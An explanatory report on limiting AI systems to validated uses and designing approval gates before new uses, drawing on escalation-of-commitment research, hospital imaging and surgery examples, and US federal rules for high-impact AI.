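A narrow scope can stop people from using a system that would help them. A hospital that used its imaging systems only as labeled would often have no AI for its youngest patients. A company that had to approve every new use of a general-purpose model would lose much of what it paid for. Workers might also switch to personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

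Schnurr warns that if the threshold for changing a purpose is too low, many ordinary users of AI assistants would become providers of high-risk systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that published his paper, and they would benefit from a high threshold. But he is right that it would be excessive to make a company follow a developer's rules because one employee used an assistant to summarise a CV. A better threshold would depend on how much the output affects the decision. If a manager receives 200 applications and reads only the 20 the assistant recommends, the assistant has in effect rejected 180 people, even if the manager makes the final choice.

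For a general-purpose system, listing the forbidden uses makes more sense than listing the permitted ones. A company could let staff use an assistant for anything except decisions about jobs, credit or medical care, and require testing before allowing those. For a specialised system such as an X-ray reader, a short list of permitted uses is more practical, because the maker has tested only a few uses and most others would need new evidence.

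The harm from a narrow scope also depends on how long it takes to widen the scope. A maker that foresees a change can include it in a change control plan. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act will let makers of more kinds of products, including medical devices, test high-risk systems in real conditions, subject to safeguards. A hospital can often test an imaging system on stored X-rays within weeks.

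The objection is strongest for people with rare conditions, who may be too few for a proper test. A doctor might reasonably want to try the system on one such patient, knowing its limits and checking the result herself. A scoping policy can allow that as a recorded exception for that patient, without changing the settings for everyone else.

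## Approval gates before a system is put to a new use

A short list of permitted uses is only practical if the organization can add to it. A deployment gate is a decision point where the organization must approve a system, based on stated evidence, before putting it to a new use. For example, if a hospital wants to extend an X-ray system from adults to children, somebody has to look at test results for children and approve or refuse. Managers who want more from an expensive purchase will press for approval, so a badly designed gate may block few new uses.

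Psychologists have been testing ways to reduce escalation of commitment since the 1980s. Nearly all their experiments concern progress decisions about failing projects, whereas putting a working system to a new use is a utilization decision. The findings therefore apply most directly to the later decision of whether to end the new use if it goes badly.

### Targets, rules and the wording of the choice

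Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies in a business scenario. People were less committed to a losing course of action when missing minimum targets would lead to a change of policy. They were also less committed when they expected others to judge them on how they had reached the decision. Judging them on the outcome tended to increase their commitment.

The result on accountability did not replicate. Other researchers repeated the experiment as closely as they could, then ran it again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. Neither form had any effect. Asking a committee to explain its reasoning still helps anyone who reviews the decision later, but it may not change the decision.

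*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments that tested five ways to help senior executives decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Better information and stopping rules that the executives wrote themselves at launch made little difference. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, slightly ahead of a stopping rule set for the executives in advance. Neither completely removed the bias toward keeping the product.

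People who write their own rule may feel free to reinterpret it. If so, a hospital department that sets its own pass mark for an AI system is not much constrained by it, and someone else should set the mark.

It may also help to describe the original purchase as a real option, in which a company pays now for the right, but not the duty, to go further if things turn out well. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that people who had received the original information in this form took later bad news more seriously and escalated their commitment less, and that keeping the same decision-maker became an advantage. A hospital could describe its X-ray system as a purchase for use on adults, plus an option to use it on other patients. The option would lapse unless the system passed a test.

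How gatekeepers think also seems to matter. In *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping*, Eliëns and colleagues (2018) found that gatekeepers who reasoned through a case were less likely to escalate their commitment than those who followed their intuition. The study included an experiment that randomly prompted experienced practitioners to think in one of these two ways before deciding.

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested the wording of the choice. They told students in Hong Kong that a project to hide planes from radar had used half of its $10 million budget when a competitor launched a better product. The first group was told the project would end unless they authorised more money, and the second that it would continue unless they stopped it. The students' ratings of their willingness to continue, from 0 to 100, averaged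 57 in the first group and 40 in the second.

This result is surprising because people often leave a default alone. Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to act, and carrying on was the only action open to the first group. The gap was smaller in two later experiments with American online workers, at 9 and 11 points, and the average effect across all four experiments was d = 0.37. The effect is modest and concerns what people said about an imaginary project, but it complicates the case for approvals that expire.

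### Whether a new decision-maker helps

The case for replacing the decision-maker rests largely on Staw's 1976 experiment with business students, which linked escalation to personal responsibility. *Vicarious Entrapment* describes the usual explanation, that people add money hoping to prove their first decision was right. By that explanation, someone who did not make the first decision lacks this motive.

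Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed attempt, 365 participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

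In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) asked 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm to imagine that the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000, and that the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. That chance was worth $20,000, so stopping was the better choice. Half were told that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The results gave only conditional support for having different people decide whether to start a project and whether to continue it. Telling people that the original decision had been reasonable, to make failure less threatening, did not reduce escalation as predicted.

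When a bank admits that a borrower won't repay, it must set money aside for the loss and eventually write off the loan. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks tended to take both steps after a change of senior executives. Bad loans did not predict which executives left, so the banks were probably not just dismissing executives for their losses.

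*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* strengthens the evidence that replacing the person in charge matters. It studied Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, regardless of the state of the banks' loans. Their successors set aside more money for future losses and lent less.

Neither study shows that sunk costs held back the earlier executives. A new chief executive can blame old losses on a predecessor and will look better later if those losses are already in the accounts. This motive would make a newcomer more willing to admit bad loans even if the predecessor had judged the loans fairly. In a hospital, the same motive could lead a new executive to reject a good system because someone else bought it.

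A newcomer may also be less independent than she looks. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports experiments in which second decision-makers who identified with the first one escalated their commitment to that person's decision. The deputy of the executive who signed the contract is therefore a poor choice to approve the new use.

Changing the decision-maker partway through a project can also affect the cost estimates people give at the start. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment in which Brüggen and Luft had 84 business students act as managers proposing projects and superiors choosing between them. Each project cost between 70 and 90 experimental dollars, and only the proposer had an estimate of the cost. Proposers understated this estimate by an average of 3.66 experimental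 dollars when the same superior would decide whether to continue the project, and by 5.22 when someone else would. Brüggen and Luft suggest that proposers who are less sure of later funding care less about a reputation for honest forecasts. An organization could reduce this problem by keeping each manager's forecasts and showing them to whoever judges that manager's next proposal.

| Remedy | Result | Tested on real decisions in organizations? |
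|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Less escalation in a scenario | No |
| Accountability for the process | Less at first, but two later experiments found no effect | No |
| Stopping rule written by the decision-maker | Little help | No, but with senior executives |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance by others | Among the best remedies | No, but with senior executives |
| New decision-maker | Among the best remedies, though replications of the underlying theory are mixed | Yes, in banks |
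| First decision presented as an option | Less escalation | No |
| Stopping presented as the action | Less escalation in scenarios | No |

Bringing in a new decision-maker and following a rule set by others are the best-supported remedies, but all of this evidence comes from failing projects and loans. No study in the table tested whether a remedy prevented an organization from using a working system for a task nobody had validated it for.

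### Handing the decision to an AI model

An AI model has no career to protect, so an organization might ask one to decide instead. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran a version of Staw's experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model showed the opposite of escalation, giving the same division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million when its first investment had gone badly, compared with $14.41 million when it had gone well.

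The results changed when the model did not decide alone. Two copies that discussed the investment as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, and a copy with a subordinate adviser did so in 46.2%. When a prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades and whose finances depended on it, it gave that division 69% of the money on average. The model dates from April 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

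*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. In all 2,000 responses to sunk-cost scenarios, Jev declined to invest. But mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original scenario, and from 0% to about 9% in an adapted one. Software that sent any proposal above 5% for further consideration would therefore forward these proposals only when past spending was mentioned.

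Delegating bids to much simpler software seems to reduce sunk-cost effects in online auctions. Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012), in *Beating Irrationality*, analysed about 7,000 auctions on a German website where people pay for each bid. Among bidders who used an automated bidding agent, the effect of past investment on irrational decisions was about half as large. They suggest this is because these bidders had put in less time and effort. However, people chose whether to use the agent, and those who did may have been more disciplined anyway.

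A hospital could use a model to help prepare a case, as long as the prompt doesn't mention the system's cost. It would be unwise to let several models debate the case and treat their agreement as independent support.

### A gate for one new use

Suppose a hospital is about to buy an AI system that reads adults' chest X-rays, and expects that someone will later ask to use it on children. The hospital can decide before buying the system how it will judge that request.

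The hospital should decide what evidence it will require before it pays, much as a manufacturer does in a change control plan. In the Freiburg study of children's X-rays, the system built for adults detected 175 of 200 abnormal images (87.5%) at its usual setting. Managers who chose the pass mark after seeing that result could approve the extension with a mark of 85% or refuse it with a mark of 90%. OpenAI had no advance rule for what to do when some testers felt uneasy about its April 2025 update, and it released the update.

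The rule also has to allow for chance. If a system detects 87.5% of 200 abnormal images, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 92%. With only 50 images, the range would be roughly 78% to 97%. The hospital should therefore state the minimum number of images, the pass mark, and whether the lower end of the range has to meet that mark.

Nobody can foresee every use before buying a system, especially a general-purpose one. For unexpected uses, the hospital can at least decide in advance how to test them, including who runs the test and what current practice the system has to match. Someone outside the department that wants the new use can then set the exact passing threshold before the test begins.

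Whoever decides on a new use should not be the executive who approved the purchase or someone who reports to that executive. In a large hospital, a patient-safety committee with its own budget could decide. If a small hospital has nobody suitable, it could share a committee with other hospitals.

The written case should leave out the purchase price. It should also leave out the average cost per scan, which can make extra use look like a saving. The committee may know what the system cost anyway, so these omissions probably matter less than the choice of committee. The case should list only the costs the new use will add, such as licence fees, radiologists' time and follow-up scans after false alarms, alongside the expected benefit to patients. It should also include the price of a second system made for children, since buyers may avoid a better product that makes their first purchase look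 wasteful.

Each new use needs its own approval. The Freiburg system was much less accurate for the youngest children, so a single approval for "children" could have hidden the problem. A general-purpose assistant would need approval only for uses that a company's policy forbids by default.

Finally, approval should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the hospital's patients change. If nobody renews it, the use should stop. Without an expiry date, a use approved on weak evidence can continue for years because no one has a reason to review it.

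Feldman and Wong's experiments suggest a drawback to approvals that expire. The committee must act to continue, while stopping happens if it does nothing, and people in the experiments were more willing to continue after bad news when the choice was worded that way. The hospital can avoid this by requiring action for either choice. The renewal form could require the committee to sign either a one-year renewal or an order returning children's X-rays to the radiologists.

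### Why one hospital can't detect a rare injury

A hospital can measure a detection rate with a few hundred stored X-rays, but rare injuries to patients are much harder to measure. In the Medicare study of gallbladder surgery, serious bile duct injuries affected 0.2% of laparoscopic patients and 0.7% of robotic patients. A hospital might want its own evidence before approving the robot for this operation, or a year's results before renewing the approval.

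The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the injury rate with the older method, 0.002, and p₂ is the rate with the new one, 0.007. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first term is 7.84, the sum in brackets is 0.008947 and the divisor is 0.000025, so n is about 2,800.

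| Rise in the rate of a complication | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 0.2% to 0.7% | 2,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | 11,700 |

The last row uses the smaller difference that the Medicare researchers found when they tried to remove the effect of patient selection. That difference is roughly half the 0.7% injury rate, so the study needed to detect it is about four times as large.

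Few hospitals could run even the smaller study. A hospital that removed 400 gallbladders a year, half of them with the robot, would need 14 years to reach 2,800 in each group. The hospital would learn little from its early results. If its true injury rate with the robot were 0.7%, it would have about a 50% chance of seeing no injuries in its first 100 robotic operations. Even 300 operations without an injury would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

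Pooling data across hospitals could provide enough patients for a comparison in roughly three years. The Michigan registry that Sheetz and colleagues used recorded 62,854 gallbladder removals at 73 hospitals in six and a half years, or about 9,700 a year. At the 2018 robotic share of 7.5%, about 725 of those patients a year would have robotic surgery. About 2,200 robotic patients would be enough because the comparison group would be so much larger. Patients would not be randomly assigned, so the researchers would still have to account for selection bias.

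A single hospital should therefore base its approval on local tests for accuracy and common complications, and on pooled data for rare injuries. If no pooled data exist, the hospital could approve the new use on condition that it contributes its results to a registry. The approval would lapse if the registry data showed harm.

### The US government's rules for high-impact AI

American federal agencies already have to pass a gate before they use "high-impact" AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the rules in memo M-25-21, which took effect on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services.

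Before deploying a high-impact AI system, a federal agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system for poor performance and harm, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. It must also train staff to oversee the system, and it must offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by the system's decisions. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that an agency must stop or pause any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

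Federal rules for medical AI are fairly demanding. Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that AI that affects diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact by default, and that tests must simulate the outcomes expected in real use. A federal hospital extending an adult X-ray system to children would therefore have good reason to test it on children first.

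AI bundled with another product may be easier to miss. Covington notes that the policies target software used mainly for its AI, not software in which AI is incidental. A tool like Epic's sepsis model, which came with a hospital's records software, might look incidental even though staff act on its warnings.

M-25-21 requires an agency to produce evidence, but the agency decides whether it is good enough. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the minimum practices. The agency has to track each waiver, report it to OMB and publish it with a justification, which should discourage careless waivers.

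However, chief AI officers have a reason to approve new uses even when someone else signed the original contract, because their job is to spread AI through their agencies. The memo redefines them as "change agents and AI advocates", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk.

IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that agencies had a year to show they were following the risk practices. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told IAPP that the rules refined ones already in place under President Biden, so agencies did not have to start over.

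That year ended in April 2026, and several agencies have since moved towards looser rules. In August, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, said that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The definition allows this reading, because AI that supports a decision need not be a principal basis for it. But an agency can avoid the gate by describing a use as support, whatever its staff do with the output.

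In October, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the change alarmed experts. The officer may grant few waivers, but a prohibition that one official can lift is much closer to an ordinary approval rule.

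Staff shortages can weaken safeguards even where the rules stay the same. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an agency approved a system on the assumption that staff would check its output, the approval should lapse when those staff leave.

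These changes don't appear to result from sunk-cost pressure. The administration would still want agencies to use more AI, and the agencies would still have fewer people, if the software had been free. But the changes do show that an organization can weaken an approval gate without abolishing it, by reclassifying a use, expanding the power to waive the rules, or cutting the staff who carry them out.

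Published inventories and waivers help track compliance, but like the hospital surveys, they don't show how demanding the tests were. An outside auditor could choose 50 high-impact uses at random and check whether each test came before deployment, covered the people the agency uses the system on, and led the agency to refuse or change the use.

### Accreditation, payment and purchase approval

Hospitals outside the federal government face several other kinds of gate, none of which covers every new use of an AI system.

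| Gate | When it applies | Who decides | Whether it covers each new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Before a federal agency deploys high-impact AI | The agency | Yes, if the agency classes the use as high-impact |
| Joint Commission guidance | Before and during use | The hospital | Only if the hospital chooses |
| Medicare payment tied to evidence | When a hospital seeks payment | Medicare | Only for treatments that Medicare names |
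| State approval of large purchases | Before the purchase | A state agency | No |

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a formal structure for governing AI, check systems for risk and bias, and monitor their performance after deployment. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. Shared reports could reveal rare harms that a single hospital would miss. However, voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a reliable injury rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

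The guidance was voluntary when it appeared. Accreditation could give it much more force, because hospitals depend on accreditation for their reputation and often use it to qualify for Medicare payment. Hospitals would have a reason to test a system locally for each use if inspectors asked to see those tests, but they could pass without testing if inspectors asked only whether they had an AI policy.

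Medicare can go further by paying for a treatment only if hospitals collect evidence about it. In the 1990s it did this with an operation to remove damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema, which had spread quickly on weak evidence. Medicare stopped paying for the surgery except within a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial. In 2001 the researchers reported that, among patients with the worst lung function, 16% of the 69 who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of the 70 who had medical treatment alone. The full results in 2003 showed no overall survival benefit, but patients with damage mainly in the upper lungs and low exercise capacity lived longer if they had surgery.

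Without the payment rule, surgeons might have kept operating on the patients for whom surgery was most dangerous. But the trial took years to produce an answer, and until then, patients who would have benefited could get the operation through Medicare only by joining the trial and accepting that they might not receive it.

Sheetz and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators and Medicare consider covering robotic surgery on condition that hospitals contribute data, as Medicare did when it created registries for stents in the carotid arteries of the neck. Hospitals could then check whether the evidence supports using a robot for a given operation before allowing their surgeons to do so.

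This payment condition would be harder to enforce for routine surgery. Medicare pays no more for a robotic gallbladder removal than for a laparoscopic one, so a hospital could leave the robot off the bill and still be paid. Enforcement would be harder still for an AI system that helps a radiologist, because the hospital often gets no separate payment for the system that Medicare could withhold. Medicare would have to attach the condition to payment for the scan itself, and refusing to pay for a scan because of the software that analysed it could harm the patient.

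Many American states require hospitals to get approval, known as a certificate of need, before they add certain services or buy certain expensive equipment. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pressed other states to follow in 1974, then repealed the federal requirement in the 1980s, and some states have since dropped or narrowed their laws. State laws differ in which equipment they cover and the price at which a purchase needs approval.

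The best time to prevent sunk-cost pressure is at purchase approval, because the hospital hasn't yet spent the money. A state agency could ask how many patients fall within a machine's validated uses. If the number was far below the machine's capacity, the agency could refuse the purchase or suggest that the hospital share a machine with a neighbour, which would leave no idle capacity to fill.

But after the purchase, the agency usually has no say over which patients the hospital treats. Approval could even add to the pressure if the hospital had promised a certain volume to get it. These laws also protect established hospitals from competition, since a hospital that already has a machine can object when a rival applies for one. The federal competition authorities have criticised the laws for this. The laws would also miss most AI, because a software licence is often an annual expense below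 the threshold for a large purchase.

### The cost of delay

An approval gate harms patients if it delays a use that works. Suppose a hospital is considering using an X-ray system on children. If the system works on them, it would help radiologists find ten abnormalities a year that they would otherwise miss. If it doesn't, it would mislead them into missing 20 more before anyone noticed. Testing it for three months first would mean 2.5 more missed abnormalities if the system works and 20 fewer if it doesn't. The test is worth doing if the chance of failure is above 11%, since 0.11 × 20 is about the same as 0.89 × 2.5. If the test took a year, the chance of failure would have to be above 33%.

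This calculation assumes that the test always gives the right answer, so the real thresholds are somewhat higher. A hospital can reduce the cost of testing by keeping a labelled set of past X-rays ready. It can then run a test in weeks and justify testing even those uses that will probably succeed. For a low-risk use that staff can easily reverse, such as drafting a letter that a doctor will read, an approval gate may cost more than it saves.

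A long delay also gives staff a reason to bypass the gate by switching to personal accounts. The organization could set a deadline for each decision, but a missed deadline should not count as approval. If it did, managers could get a new use approved by overloading the committee.

### How a gate becomes a formality

Many companies have long used approval gates in product development. They release money in stages and review a project's business case before each one, so that they can drop a bad idea before spending much on it. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) studied this process at the phone maker Sony Ericsson and found that commitment to a project could escalate as it passed through the gates.

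Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the product and reluctant to update the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this attracted seemed to make the company less likely to drop the project. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

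This is some of the most relevant evidence on gates because it comes from real decisions by companies. It again concerns unfinished products, so the desire to complete them probably played a part, but the first problem could easily arise with AI. If a committee asks only whether there is evidence against a new use, an untested use will pass because nobody has looked for problems. The committee should refuse any use that lacks evidence in its favour.

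When an approval comes up for renewal, a hospital department that has relied on a system for a year may resubmit the original test results instead of running a new test. Requiring evidence that is less than a year old and comes from the version now in use would prevent this.

An organization can check whether its approval gate still works. If a committee has approved all of its last 60 proposals, it may be approving them without proper review, or managers may be sending it only good ones. To find out, an auditor could submit a fictitious but realistic proposal whose test results fall just below the pass mark. A committee that approved it would probably approve a real proposal with similar results.
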